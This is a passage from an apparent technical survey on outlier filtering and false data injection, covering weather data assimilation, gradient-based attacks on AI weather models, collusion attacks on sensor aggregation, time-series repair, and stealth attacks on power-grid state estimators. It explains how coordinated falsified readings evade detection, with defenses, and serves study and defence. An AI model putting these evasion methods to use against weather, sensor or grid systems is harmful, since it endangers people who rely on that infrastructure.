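A single outlier, however extreme, moves the analysis by one unit. Nine agreeing readings, all of which the old checks would have rejected, move it as far as they would without a filter.

### How much the forecasts gained

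When Tavolato and Isaksen reran storm Martin with the new rule, every pressure station kept a weight of at least 16% on their scale. The storm's centre moved west to its observed position, and the pressure there fell significantly.

The gain for Lothar was much smaller. The lowest pressure in the analysis fell from 978.0 to 976.9 hPa, closing only 1.1 hPa of a 15.6 hPa gap. Also running the model on a finer grid lowered it to 974.3 hPa. Most of the remaining error probably came from a grid too coarse for such a small storm rather than from the filter.

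Over three months of trials in 2008, the new rule slightly improved forecasts for Europe and the rest of the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, and made no clear difference in the southern hemisphere. A few forecasts improved much more. In June 2008, several weather models produced exceptionally poor five-day forecasts for Europe. ECMWF's poor forecast stemmed from the old check rejecting balloon and aircraft readings over North America, most of them only just outside the limit. Including those readings greatly improved the forecast. The new rule also lowered the central pressures in the analyses of Hurricanes Ike and Bill, bringing them closer to the measured values.

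The gains are small on average but very large in a few cases, as one should expect since the two rules treat most readings alike. A designer who judges a filter by its average accuracy may therefore hardly notice its effect on storm readings.

### What the gentler rule gives an attacker

The old checks prevented an attacker from changing the analysis with a wildly false pressure reading. With the Huber norm, an attacker can always shift the analysis a little, and can shift it further by controlling more stations. The software cannot distinguish three stations sending false readings that agree from three stations correctly reporting a storm. In a dense network like France's, true readings from other stations would counteract the false ones, so isolated stations are easier targets.

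The change also gives more influence to readings that look ordinary, including false ones that an attacker keeps close to the forecast. ECMWF reduced its assumed observation errors to 80% of their former value on average, because the old figures had been inflated to allow for outliers. In the simple formula above, if the two errors were equal before, this raises the weight of an ordinary reading from 50% to 61%.

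While Tavolato and Isaksen were testing the rule, a weather station in Antarctica was sending hourly pressure readings that were about 18 hPa off, very likely because someone had entered the wrong altitude. For the first week of the test, the background check rejected nearly all of them. Then the gap between the readings and the background narrowed slightly, and a few got through. Each had a small weight, but they were all wrong in the same direction, so together they shifted the analysis. The next forecast started from the shifted analysis and so was closer to the station's next readings. After four more rounds of assimilation, or about two days, the background had moved roughly 8 hPa towards the false value.

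A separate routine that corrects constant station errors then made matters worse. It could only handle errors of up to 15 hPa, so it had not acted on the original gap. Once the gap had shrunk, the routine removed the remainder as if it were the station's whole error, leaving the analysis wrong by about 9 hPa from then on. Raising the limit to 25 hPa solved the problem, and the routine then corrected the station by 17 hPa. Tavolato and Isaksen noticed the error only because they had a second analysis to compare with.

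This closely resembles gradual poisoning, except that the station never changed what it reported, a difference that favours an attacker. The forecast came to match the false reading because each forecast depended on the analysis before it.

### Changes too small for any threshold

ECMWF's filters act on readings that are far from the forecast. Recent attacks on AI weather models use changes too small to trigger either the old rule or the new one. These attacks are false data injection because they alter a trained model's input, although an altered analysis kept in the archive could also end up in later training data.

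In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google AI model that forecasts global weather in 12-hour steps from two successive analyses. They used the model's gradients, which measure how each input affects the forecast, to search for the most effective small changes to the inputs. The changes had to average zero, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25% of the typical background error, or 0.0025°C if that error were 1°C. They chose this limit as a cautious estimate of what someone controlling one of about 100 weather satellites could do.

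For each of 100 large cities, they picked a random date in 2022 and tried to create a false forecast of extreme weather two days ahead. Changes of about 0.08% of the background error were enough on average to produce extreme heat or wind in the forecast, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the full 0.25%, the attack added 24.6°C to the forecast temperature, or 221 mm of rain in 12 hours. The attack could also hide real events. When they altered the data from before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the forecast no longer showed the storm reaching land near New Orleans.

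Imgrund and colleagues then tested whether a defender could detect the changes statistically. They assumed the defender knew the normal amount of error in the data exactly, which no real weather service does, and checked whether its variance had increased. This test detected at most 3.07% of their attacks. The increase is hard to detect because variances of independent errors add, so noise with a standard deviation 0.25% as large as the normal error's raises the variance by only about 0.0006%.

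They conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence. That seems too strong, because they tested only for the amount of noise, and changes designed to steer a model have a structure that random errors lack. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) indicate how much this structure matters. The AI model they attacked, FourCastNet, gives almost the same average forecast when random noise is added to its input, but designed changes steered it towards a chosen false state. They could limit these changes to temperature alone or to South America, and they smoothed them to avoid a visible patch on the map.

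In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that does check for structure. Their attack alters the input to GraphCast, another Google model, so that the forecast cyclone follows a track the attacker chose. The detector learns the usual patterns in genuine weather data and scores how badly an input fits them. The table gives the share of attacks on ten major cyclones that it caught at three thresholds. Each threshold is named after the share of genuine inputs that score below it.

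| Detector | 95% threshold | 98% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on genuine data | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Also adjusted using examples of the attack | 80% | 70% | 0% |

Adjusting the detector for the known attack helped a great deal, and it raised no false flags on the genuine inputs for the same storms. But the test covered only ten storms and used the same attack method the detector had been adjusted for. At the strictest threshold, the detector still caught nothing. The attack is also far less subtle than the one on GenCast, since it can change a value by up to three standard deviations.

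Some of those changes were large enough for a simple range check to catch. In the altered inputs, one measure of the height of the upper atmosphere reached a value about 8% above the highest in the data for 285 real cyclones. Deng and colleagues expect that a tighter limit on the changes would prevent this, but it might also weaken the attack, which already worked poorly for distant targets. For Hurricane Zeta, the attack could shift the forecast track by about 240 km on average, but when they tried for 755 km, the forecast lost the original track without producing the intended one.

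In each of these experiments, the attacker had full access to the forecasting model and changed its gridded input directly, without altering readings at a real instrument. The changes came after the point where a weather service would have screened the observations and merged them with others. Somebody who controlled one satellite would have to get the right pattern through that process, and keep doing so as new forecasts replaced old ones. This may become easier, since newer models such as AIFS-DOP, which *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) cites, forecast from observations alone. An attacker could then calculate directly which readings to change.

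A weather service could compare the AI forecast with one from a conventional physics-based model whenever the AI predicts something extreme. Imgrund and colleagues see two weaknesses. The AI model sometimes correctly predicts an extreme event before the conventional one does, so disagreement doesn't prove an attack. And if an attacker has hidden a storm, the AI forecast shows nothing extreme, so the service doesn't run the comparison.

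## Weighting and repairing readings in sensor networks

ECMWF can compare a suspect barometer reading with a forecast of the whole atmosphere. Most sensor networks have no such forecast, so their software compares each sensor with the other sensors, which usually leads to down-weighting, or each reading with the ones before and after it, which usually leads to repair. Both methods work well on ordinary faults, but they can also remove a real event from the record, and an attacker who knows the method can evade either one.

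### Iterative filtering

A wireless sensor network consists of many small devices that measure quantities such as temperature and send their readings by radio. Nearby sensors usually report to one device, the aggregator, which combines their readings into a single value and passes it on. The simplest method is to take the average, but one sensor with a large enough error can shift the average by any amount.

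Sensors in these networks often stand unattended in places an attacker can reach, as *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2013) points out. Someone who captures a sensor can read its secret keys and send false readings with valid signatures, so cryptography doesn't prevent this attack. The aggregator therefore has to work out from the readings themselves which sensors to trust.

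Iterative filtering estimates the true value and the reliability of the sensors together. It works as follows:

1. Give every sensor the same weight and average the readings.
2. Measure how far each sensor's readings lie from that average.
3. Give distant sensors less weight and close ones more.
4. Take the weighted average, and return to step 2 until the result stops changing.

In the version by de Kerchove and Van Dooren that Rezvani and colleagues examine, the aggregator collects a batch of T readings from each sensor. If x_i,t is the reading of sensor i at time t, r_t the current estimate and w_i the sensor's weight, then

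r_t = Σ w_i x_i,t / Σ w_i, and d_i = (1/T) Σ (x_i,t − r_t)²,

where the first two sums run over the sensors and the last over the times. The distance d_i is a mean squared residual. The simplest rule for the new weight is the reciprocal, w_i = 1/d_i.

Suppose five sensors in a warehouse report 19.8, 20.0, 20.2, 20.4 and 60.0°C, and the fifth has a damaged circuit. The table shows two rounds of reweighting, using one reading per sensor to keep the arithmetic short.

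| Sensor reading (°C) | Share of weight at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8 | 20% | 22.8% | 7.2% |
| 20.0 | 20% | 24.0% | 11.8% |
| 20.2 | 20% | 25.2% | 22.4% |
| 20.4 | 20% | 26.5% | 58.6% |
| 60.0 | 20% | 1.5% | 0.004% |
| Weighted average | 28.1 | 20.7 | 20.3 |

The plain average of 28.1°C is wrong for every part of the warehouse. But the four good sensors are about 8 degrees from it, while the broken one is 32 degrees away. Because the distances are squared, the broken sensor loses nearly all its weight in the first round. Further rounds bring the estimate to 20.2°C.

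Now suppose that the fifth sensor works perfectly and hangs above a burning waste bin. The readings are the same, so the aggregator again reports 20.2°C. That is a fair figure for the rest of the building, but a fire alarm that relies on it would not go off, and a model trained on the aggregated record would learn nothing about fires. Maintenance staff who look at the weights would conclude that the fifth sensor needs replacing.

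If the fire reaches a second sensor, the estimate hardly changes. When it reaches a third, the hot sensors become the majority and the estimate jumps to their level, while the two sensors still in cool air lose their weight. The estimate therefore reflects the fire only once it covers most of the building.

### The collusion attack

With the weight 1/d, a sensor's weight grows without limit as its distance from the estimate approaches zero. In the warehouse example, the last rounds give almost all the weight to the sensor at 20.2°C, even though its neighbours are just as good. Rezvani and colleagues found the same problem when they ran the method on temperatures from eight sensors in an Intel research laboratory. After six rounds, one sensor had a weight of about 6.5 billion and the next highest had 322, so the output was just the readings of the sensor with the highest weight.

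This does little harm when the favoured sensor is honest, but Rezvani and colleagues realised that an attacker can choose the favoured sensor. The first estimate is always the plain average, so the attacker uses some captured sensors to shift the average and one more to report exactly the shifted value. Because that last sensor's distance from the estimate is nearly zero in the first round, it gets an enormous weight and keeps the estimate at the shifted value in later rounds.

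They showed this with ten readings based on the Intel data. Seven honest sensors reported between 19.4 and 20.4°C, averaging 19.90. Two captured sensors reported 13.20 and 13.56, and a third reported 18.45, the average of the other nine readings. After one round, the third captured sensor had a weight of 625 million, while no honest sensor had a weight much above 1. The estimate stayed at 18.45, almost a degree below the lowest honest reading.

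When two captured sensors sent low readings but no third sensor reported the false average, iterative filtering recovered, and its estimate rose from 18.51 to 19.45. The attack therefore depends on the third sensor, whose reading looks much less suspicious than the other two. A filter that looked only for extreme values would find the two low readings and might well miss the third.

The size of the error is easy to calculate. If m of N sensors are false, and m − 1 of them report values D degrees below the honest average, the estimate ends up too low by

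(m − 1)D / (N − 1).

In the example this is 2 × 6.5 / 9, or about 1.45 degrees. D has no upper limit. If the two decoys had reported 0°C, the estimate would have settled at about 15.5°C. The attacker must have at least two sensors, know the method, and overhear the honest readings to work out the average.

A plain median would have done much better here. The median of the ten readings is 19.67, which is 0.23 below the honest average. The more elaborate method is more accurate than the median when sensors have ordinary random errors of different sizes, but its feedback loop lets three sensors in ten determine the result.

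An alternative, the affine rule, sets w = 1 − kd and picks k so that the most distant sensor gets a weight of zero. No weight can then exceed 1, so a sensor that matches the average exactly gets only slightly more weight than one that is fairly close. On the same ten readings, the affine rule settles at about 19.6. In simulations by Rezvani and colleagues, it also resisted the attack better than the reciprocal rule, though its errors were still much larger than without an attack.

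### A better starting estimate

Rezvani and colleagues trace the weakness to the first step, which gives every sensor the same weight. To fix this, they compare the sensors in pairs to estimate each one's reliability before any averaging.

When two sensors measure the same temperature, subtracting one series from the other removes the true temperature and leaves only the difference between their errors. The average of that difference estimates how much warmer one sensor reads than the other. Its variance, if the errors are independent, is the sum of the two sensors' own error variances. With enough pairs, one can solve for each sensor separately. Suppose the variance of the difference is 2 for sensors A and B, 5 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. Then A and B must each have a variance of 1, and C a variance of 4. (With real data the equations never agree exactly, so the method looks for the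 values that fit them best.)

The aggregator next subtracts each sensor's estimated offset from its readings and weights the sensor by the inverse of its variance. In the small example, A and B would each get 44% of the weight and C would get 11%. Iterative filtering then starts from this weighted average instead of the plain one.

Pairwise differences can't reveal an error that all the sensors share, because it cancels along with the temperature. The method has to assume that the offsets average to zero across the network.

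Rezvani and colleagues found that attackers could still shift the result considerably even with the better start, so they added a test for collusion. An honest sensor's errors come from many small independent causes, so they should roughly follow a normal distribution. If an attacker forces a sensor to track a false average, its errors have a different distribution. The method subtracts the estimate from each sensor's readings and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure how far the resulting errors depart from a normal distribution. It discards sensors that fail and recalculates the estimate from the rest, without further iterative filtering.

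This is still an outlier filter, but it tests the shape of the errors over a whole batch instead of their size, so it can catch the sensor that reports the false average. The test allows for a constant offset because honest sensors have them too. A captured sensor that adds two degrees to its own honest readings therefore passes, since its errors remain normally distributed.

A real event, by contrast, may well fail the normality test. If a fire starts near one sensor halfway through a batch, that sensor's residuals are close to zero for the first half and then climb to 40 degrees. These residuals don't follow a normal distribution, so the method would classify the sensor as colluding and discard its readings, including the ones from before the fire.

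### Tests on simulated and real temperatures

In their 2013 tests, Rezvani and colleagues simulated 20 sensors with 400 readings each and let the attacker control up to eight of the sensors. They averaged the results over 200 runs. Under the collusion attack, the original method with reciprocal weights settled on the false value after about five rounds. From the better starting point, it took about 29 rounds but reached a reasonable estimate. The complete method was nearly as accurate with an attack as without one.

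The collusion test also performed well. The table gives its results for the simple attack, in which captured sensors only report outliers, and for the collusion attack. Each cell lists the result for reciprocal weights first, then for affine weights.

| Measure | Simple attack | Collusion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of captured sensors it caught | 94.9%, 95.0% | 100%, 100% |
| Share of flagged sensors that were captured | 94.6%, 96.7% | 96.7%, 96.9% |

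With no attack, the test wrongly flagged between about 1% and 5% of the sensors, depending on the weights and the type of noise. At 5%, a network of 20 loses one honest sensor per batch on average. That has little effect when the other 19 measure the same thing, but it could matter if the lost sensor is the only one in its corner of the building.

The simulations behind these figures favoured the method. Honest sensors' errors were normally distributed, which is what the collusion test checks for, and the attackers did not try to pass the test. Rezvani and colleagues used synthetic data because the public records from real networks don't include the true temperatures, so nobody can measure the error exactly. The simulations also contained no fires, storms or other local events, so they don't measure how often the method would discard a sensor that was the first to detect one.

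*Credibility Propagation for Robust Data Aggregation in WSNs* (Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2014), by the same group, replaces the reciprocal weights. Each sensor's weight, or credibility, depends on how likely the other sensors would have been to produce its readings, given the size of their own errors. Because the other sensors have errors, a sensor that matches the estimate perfectly gets a high but finite credibility, so no single sensor can dominate the estimate.

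This time they also used real temperatures, from 23 weather stations at the Great St Bernard pass between Switzerland and Italy, at 2,400 metres. They took one day's readings at two-minute intervals, falsified the readings from 20% of the stations in two ways, and measured how far the estimate moved. In the first attack, the captured stations sent random values between −5 and 5°C. In the second, those stations reported −5°C most of the time and +5°C during the tenth of the day that the attacker wanted to look warm.

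| Method | Average shift, random values | Average shift, coordinated values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.20°C | 1.11°C |
| Iterative filtering, affine weights | 0.14°C | 0.16°C |
| Iterative filtering, reciprocal weights | 0.07°C | 0.11°C |
| Credibility weights | 0.02°C | 0.04°C |

Every kind of weighting beat the plain average, credibility weights by a wide margin. The figures measure stability rather than accuracy, because they compare each method's output with its own output before the attack. The background data was real, but the false values were crude. The group returned to simulations to test the collusion attack. There, credibility weights combined with the collusion test again came close to the accuracy of an attack-free network.

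A second version of the method, for live data, ignores any reading more than three standard deviations from the current estimate but counts how often this happens. If the count becomes high for most of the sensors, the software treats this as a change in conditions and refits the model. It also refits when the sensors' error variances appear to have shifted. This is a sensible way to accept readings from a widespread cold front. But a fire or a local storm affects only a few sensors, so the count alone would never prompt a refit, however often those sensors detected it.

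### When half the sensors are false

The tests went up to eight captured sensors out of 20, or 40%. Testing much larger shares would not have been useful, because any method that relies on agreement between sensors fails once half of them are captured.

Three of the six thermometers in a room might read 20°C while the other three read 30°C, each with the usual small errors. The right answer is 20°C if an attacker controls the sensors reading 30°C, and 30°C if the attacker controls the others. Because the readings are identical in both cases, a rule that treats the sensors alike must give the same answer in both, and so be wrong in at least one. If the attacker controls more than half the sensors, a majority vote will favour the attacker's readings.

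When fewer than half the sensors are compromised, a method can succeed but doesn't always. A median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as most sensors are honest and all measure the same temperature. Iterative filtering with reciprocal weights has no such guarantee, as the attack using three in ten sensors showed.

The limit applies to the sensors that measure the same thing, which may be only a few of the sensors in the network. If a network has 1,000 sensors, with three in each greenhouse, an attacker needs two sensors to control one greenhouse.

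### SCREEN and the speed of change

A lone sensor has no neighbours to compare its readings with, but the readings can still show that something is wrong, because most physical quantities can change only so fast. The step check used on weather stations flags readings that change too fast. SCREEN, a method from Shaoxu Song and co-authors, repairs such readings.

An engineer first sets a lowest and a highest speed of change, s_min and s_max. For a car's mileage the lowest speed is zero, because mileage never goes down. SCREEN then looks for a repaired series x′ that obeys the limits and differs as little as possible from the original series x. In symbols, it minimises

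Σ |x_i − x′_i|

subject to s_min ≤ (x′_j − x′_i) / (t_j − t_i) ≤ s_max

for every pair of readings within a short window of time. Finding the best repair for a whole series takes a long time, so the version for live data repairs one reading at a time and considers only those in the window.

The aim is to change as little as possible because older methods changed too much. Smoothing, such as a moving average, alters almost every reading in a series, and Wang (2023) notes that most of those readings were already correct. Song, Gao and colleagues make the same argument in *Stream Data Cleaning under Speed and Acceleration Constraints* and add a second limit, on acceleration, which is how fast the speed may change.

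A simplified version of SCREEN moves each reading to the nearest value within a set limit of the previous repaired reading. In the table, that limit is 0.5°C.

| Case | Readings (°C) | After repair (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| False spike | 14.5, 14.6, **22.0**, 14.7, 14.8 | 14.5, 14.6, **15.1**, 14.7, 14.8 |
| Real jump that lasts | 14.5, 14.6, 22.0, 22.1, 22.0 | 14.5, 14.6, **15.1, 15.6, 16.1** |
| False rise while the air stays at 14.5 | 14.5, **14.9, 15.3, 15.7, 16.1** | 14.5, **14.9, 15.3, 15.7, 16.1** |

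In the first row, SCREEN works as intended, changing one reading and leaving four alone. The repaired value is a little too high because SCREEN makes the smallest permitted change, which moves the reading only to the edge of the allowed range rather than to the likely true value of about 14.6°C.

In the second row, warm air really has arrived, and the repair turns the jump into a slow climb. The repaired values would take 15 readings, or two and a half hours at ten-minute intervals, to catch up with the true ones. The full method also uses later readings and might spread the changes differently, but no series that stays within the limit can contain the jump, so the method has to change some true readings.

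The third row is an attack in which the false readings rise by 0.4°C at a time. These steps never exceed the limit, so SCREEN changes nothing. Both repaired series end at 16.1°C, one 5.9 degrees too low and the other 1.6 degrees too high.

The Spearfish record shows how large the loss can be. With a limit of 3°C per ten minutes, the simplified repair would have stretched a two-minute climb to an hour and a half, ending at nine o'clock. After the cold air returned, the repaired series would not have finished falling until half past ten.

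The same limit would have trimmed the suspected tampering in Paris, but someone who spread the same five degrees evenly over 20 minutes would have stayed below it. An acceleration limit might catch the start of a false rise, but it would miss the rest if the rise were steady, because a steady rise has no acceleration.

Speed limits are known to miss small errors, even without an attacker. In Wang's example of satellite positioning, errors of one metre are common and errors of ten metres stand out as spikes. A speed limit catches the spikes but misses the one-metre errors. It can also miss a constant offset, because the offset affects the speed of change only at the moment it starts.

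Some errors become visible only when several variables are considered together, so cleaning each channel separately can give worse results, according to *Multivariate Time Series Cleaning under Speed Constraints* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). For example, a false rise in temperature might be slow enough to pass a speed limit but conflict with the humidity readings. An attacker would then have to falsify both channels consistently.

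### Repairs in industrial use

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *EXPERIENCE*, describe how companies used SCREEN within a system called TsClean. The system flags a reading when its value, its speed of change or its acceleration lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. It then displays the reading with its neighbours so that staff can decide what to do.

In one case, the sensor was a vehicle's fuel gauge, whose reading normally falls slowly while the vehicle is moving and stays constant when it is parked. The reading rose from 22.0 to 70.3 in one minute, and the system flagged it because that speed, 0.805 per second, exceeded the threshold of about 0.037. People who looked at the graph concluded that the driver had refuelled, company staff confirmed this, and the reading was left unchanged. If SCREEN had repaired it automatically with the same threshold as its speed limit,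 the tank would have seemed to fill over about 22 minutes.

The company then began to use these flags, which were meant for cleaning outliers, to detect refuelling automatically. This worked only because someone knew that vehicles refuel and that nothing else fills a tank so quickly, since the filter treats a refuelling and a broken gauge alike.

Data from a subway train gave similar results. The system flagged a sudden drop in the time a door stood open, from thousands of milliseconds to zero, but the door time fell because the train had left the station. Liu and colleagues concluded that such readings needed no repair.

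In two other cases they did repair the data. One excavator's cooling water appeared to go from below 100°C to 512°C within seconds, which is physically impossible. Another excavator's tilt went from about 3 to about 17 and straight back. Liu and colleagues reasoned that a machine leaning that far would have tipped over and could not have righted itself. In both cases the readings had been causing false alarms, which stopped when SCREEN brought the readings back within the normal range.

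The water temperature is beyond dispute, but the tilt is less certain because the argument rests on what the excavator should be able to do, and Liu and colleagues mention no inspection. If an excavator can lurch and recover, the repair removed the warning the monitoring was meant to provide. Changing data to stop false alarms is risky in general, because readings from real events go through the same repair.

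### Iterative minimum repairing

SCREEN cannot correct a long run of errors with no sudden changes inside it. Iterative minimum repairing (IMR), which *Time Series Data Cleaning* (2020) introduces, can if someone supplies the true values of a few readings. A technician might get these by visiting the site with an accurate thermometer.

IMR works on corrections. If x_t is the original reading and y_t the repaired one, the correction is z_t = y_t − x_t. It is known where a true value is available and starts at zero everywhere else. The method assumes that errors tend to persist, so that earlier corrections help to predict the next one. In the simplest version,

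predicted z_t = φ z_(t−1),

where φ is a number fitted to the corrections so far by least squares. Versions with more terms use several earlier corrections. Each round has three steps. IMR fits φ, calculates a predicted correction for every reading without a known true value, and accepts only one of them, the smallest that differs noticeably from the current correction. Then it starts again with the updated series. Accepting the smallest change first is a form of caution, because the early estimates of φ are poor and a large mistaken repair would distort all the later ones.

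Suppose a thermometer reads 10.0°C once and then sticks at 13.0°C for four readings, although the air stays at 10.0°C. A technician has confirmed the true temperature for the first three of the five readings, so their corrections are 0, −3 and −3°C. The last two readings have no label, and IMR is set to ignore changes of less than 0.2°C.

| Round | φ | Accepted repair | Fourth reading | Fifth reading |
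|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | Fourth reading | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | Fifth reading | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 0.74 | Fourth reading | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 0.78 | Fifth reading | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 0.85 | Fourth reading | 10.4 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 0.86 | Fifth reading | 10.4 | 10.8 |

In the seventh round φ is 0.91 and both predicted changes are below 0.2°C, so the process stops, with most of the error removed. SCREEN, with a limit of 0.5°C, would have reduced the first false reading to 10.5 and then let the series climb back towards 13.0.

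*Time Series Data Cleaning* analyzes whether the repeated repairs converge to fixed values. In the simplest version, φ stays constant and each correction depends only on the one before it, so the corrections settle one after another, starting from the last known value. A correction k steps after that value is φ^k times as large as the correction at that value, so with φ = 0.5 the repair fades within a few readings. When IMR refits φ each round, as in the table, lowering the threshold below which it ignores changes brings φ closer to 1, at which point both readings are exactly 10.0.

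Repairs converge when they stop changing, but they can stop at wrong values. If the thermometer recovers and the sixth reading is a true 10.0°C, a φ close to 1 carries the correction forward and lowers that reading towards 7°C. Only another confirmed value would prevent this.

The confirmed values also give an attacker a new target. Suppose the air really had warmed to 13.0°C and someone falsely recorded 10.0 as the confirmed value for the second and third readings. The numbers are the same as before, so IMR would also pull down the next two readings, and two false labels would corrupt four readings in total.

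Research on repair deals with faults and does not cover an attacker of this kind. Song and colleagues give unreliable sensors and wrongly extracted stock prices as example sources of dirty data, and Liu and colleagues blame measurement and transmission errors. To test TsClean, Liu and colleagues inserted errors by hand into 1% to 5% of the points in two public collections of time series, Synthetic Control and Two Patterns. Repair brought the data in both collections closer to the original values and made a classifier more accurate. Replacing outliers with the median of their neighbours worked better than SCREEN on Synthetic Control and about as well on Two Patterns.

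Even at these low contamination rates, masking made the detection step less reliable as the share of errors rose, although nobody had designed the errors to evade detection.

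## False measurements in power-grid state estimation

The meters on a power grid measure different things, such as the flow on one line or the voltage at one substation, but the laws of electricity relate these measurements, so a single false reading usually conflicts with the rest. Engineers have used such conflicts to find bad readings since the 1970s. However, an attacker who knows how the grid is wired can change several readings together so that no conflict appears.

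### What a state estimator does

The state of a grid consists of the voltage and phase angle at every bus, a junction where lines, generators and customers connect. The phase angle is how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. Operators can use the state to calculate the flow on every line, including lines without meters. Software called a state estimator estimates the state from the available readings. Operators use its output to simulate which lines would overload if another line or a generator failed. Archived estimates could also serve as training data for models such as demand forecasters.

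In the simplest version, the linear or DC model, voltages are fixed and the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in phase angle between its ends. The model is

z = Hx + e,

where z holds the m readings, x the n unknown phase angles and e the meters' errors. The matrix H depends on which buses are connected and on the electrical properties of the lines. There are normally more readings than unknowns, and this surplus makes checking possible.

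Suppose three identical lines join substations A, B and C, and a generator at A supplies the other two. Let b and c be how far the phase angles at B and C lag behind A's, in units chosen so that a difference of one drives 1 MW along a line. Four meters measure the flows from A to B, A to C and B to C, and the total leaving A:

z₁ = b + e₁, z₂ = c + e₂, z₃ = c − b + e₃, z₄ = b + c + e₄.

The true state is b = 30 and c = 50, each meter has a typical error of 1 MW, and the readings are 31, 49, 21 and 80.

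The least-squares estimate is the state that makes the sum of squared residuals as small as possible, with each residual divided by its meter's typical error. The solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W is a diagonal matrix of the inverse error variances. For the four meters this reduces to b̂ = (z₁ − z₃ + z₄)/3 and ĉ = (z₂ + z₃ + z₄)/3, which gives 30 and 50. The residuals, z − Hx̂, are 1, −1, 1 and 0.

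### How the tests catch one faulty meter

The chi-squared test adds up the squared residuals, each divided by its meter's error variance. If no meter has been tampered with and the errors are normally distributed, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so an engineer can set the threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate. With four readings, two unknowns and a rate of 5%, the threshold is 5.99. The total for the untampered readings is 3, so they pass.

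If the first meter reads 12 MW too high and reports 43, the estimate of b rises to 34, the residuals become 9, −1, 5 and −4, and the total rises to 123. The test shows that something is wrong but not which meter is faulty, because the bad reading has also pulled the estimate away from the good readings.

Engineers commonly use the largest-normalised-residual test to find the false reading. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) describes the test, which divides each residual by its standard deviation. For equally accurate meters with errors of one unit, that standard deviation is the square root of the matching diagonal entry of I − H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ. In the example, it is 0.82 for the first two meters and 0.58 for the others. The normalised residuals are 11.0, 1.2, 8.7 and 6.9 in size, so the test correctly picks the first meter. Without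 that meter, the estimate is 29.5 and 50, and the other three readings agree again.

### A change that leaves no residual

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that these tests have a complete blind spot. Let the attacker add a vector a to the readings, and choose a = Hc for any shift c in the state. The new estimate is

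(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly as before. Every single residual stays the same, so lowering the threshold or replacing the chi-squared test with another test on the residuals cannot help.

To make b look 12 units larger in the example, the attacker chooses c = (12, 0), which changes the four readings by 12, 0, −12 and 12.

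| Readings | A to B | A to C | B to C | Leaving A | Estimate of b and c | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 31 | 49 | 21 | 80 | 30, 50 | 3 |
| One faulty meter | **43** | 49 | 21 | 80 | 34, 50 | 123 |
| Coordinated attack | **43** | 49 | **9** | **92** | 42, 50 | 3 |

The coordinated attack falsifies three of the four readings and moves the estimate further than the single fault did, but the test total is the same as for unaltered data. Dán and Sandberg explain in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that the test reacts only when readings are too far from any physically possible state. The false readings match a possible state, because they are what accurate meters would show if B were using 34 MW instead of 10 and C were using 58 MW instead of 70.

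### What the attacker must know and control

To calculate Hc, the attacker needs H, and so must know the grid's current layout and line properties. The attacker must also be able to alter every reading whose entry in Hc is not zero, either at the meter or on its way to the control centre.

Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated attacks on five standard test grids with between 9 and 300 buses. The largest has 299 unknown phase angles and 1,122 meters. In every grid, four meters were enough for an attacker who could choose the meters and didn't mind which phase angle was wrong. Falsifying the phase angle of a substation at the end of a single line takes four meters, because the attacker must change the readings for the flow at both ends of the line and for the power entering or leaving the grid at both substations. Shifting one particular phase angle took at most ten meters in most cases. Shifting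 ten chosen angles in the largest grid took between 55 and 140.

An attacker who can't choose which meters to control needs many more of them. When the attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, an attack was possible about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid but about 10% in the 118-bus grid. An attack is always possible once the attacker controls m − n + 1 meters, which is three in the small example and 824 in the 300-bus grid.

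The small figures therefore apply to a very well-informed attacker. In a longer version of the paper under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) stress that maintenance and breakdowns often change the grid's layout, that normally only control centres have the current layout, and that many meters are inside protected substations. They add that experienced operators may notice a problem that the software doesn't detect.

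### Protecting meters and adding new ones

The most direct defense is to secure some of the meters so that nobody can change their readings. In the example, securing any two is enough. If the flows from A to B and from A to C are secure, an undetectable attack must leave both unchanged, which forces both entries of c to be zero.

To detect these attacks, the operator must generally protect n meters whose readings alone would determine the whole state. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting such a basic set is both necessary and sufficient. Every remaining attack then changes the residuals, but a small change can stay under the threshold, as ordinary errors do.

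For the 300-bus grid this means 299 secure meters, or 27% of the total. Dán and Sandberg point out that meters capable of encryption seemed rare and cost money to install. The count falls well below n if an operator can secure all the meters at a substation together. Every unprotected substation must then be directly connected to a protected one, though this alone doesn't guarantee safety. An operator who cannot afford full protection can still secure part of the grid. According to *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013), a phase angle is safe from attack exactly when the protected meters alone determine it.

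Extra meters help less unless they are secure. Teixeira and colleagues calculated how many readings an attacker would have to change to falsify each measurement in a 27-bus model grid. About a third of the measurements could be falsified by changing three or four readings. Metering everything that could be metered increased the number of readings an attacker would have to change, but every measurement that had been open to attack remained so.

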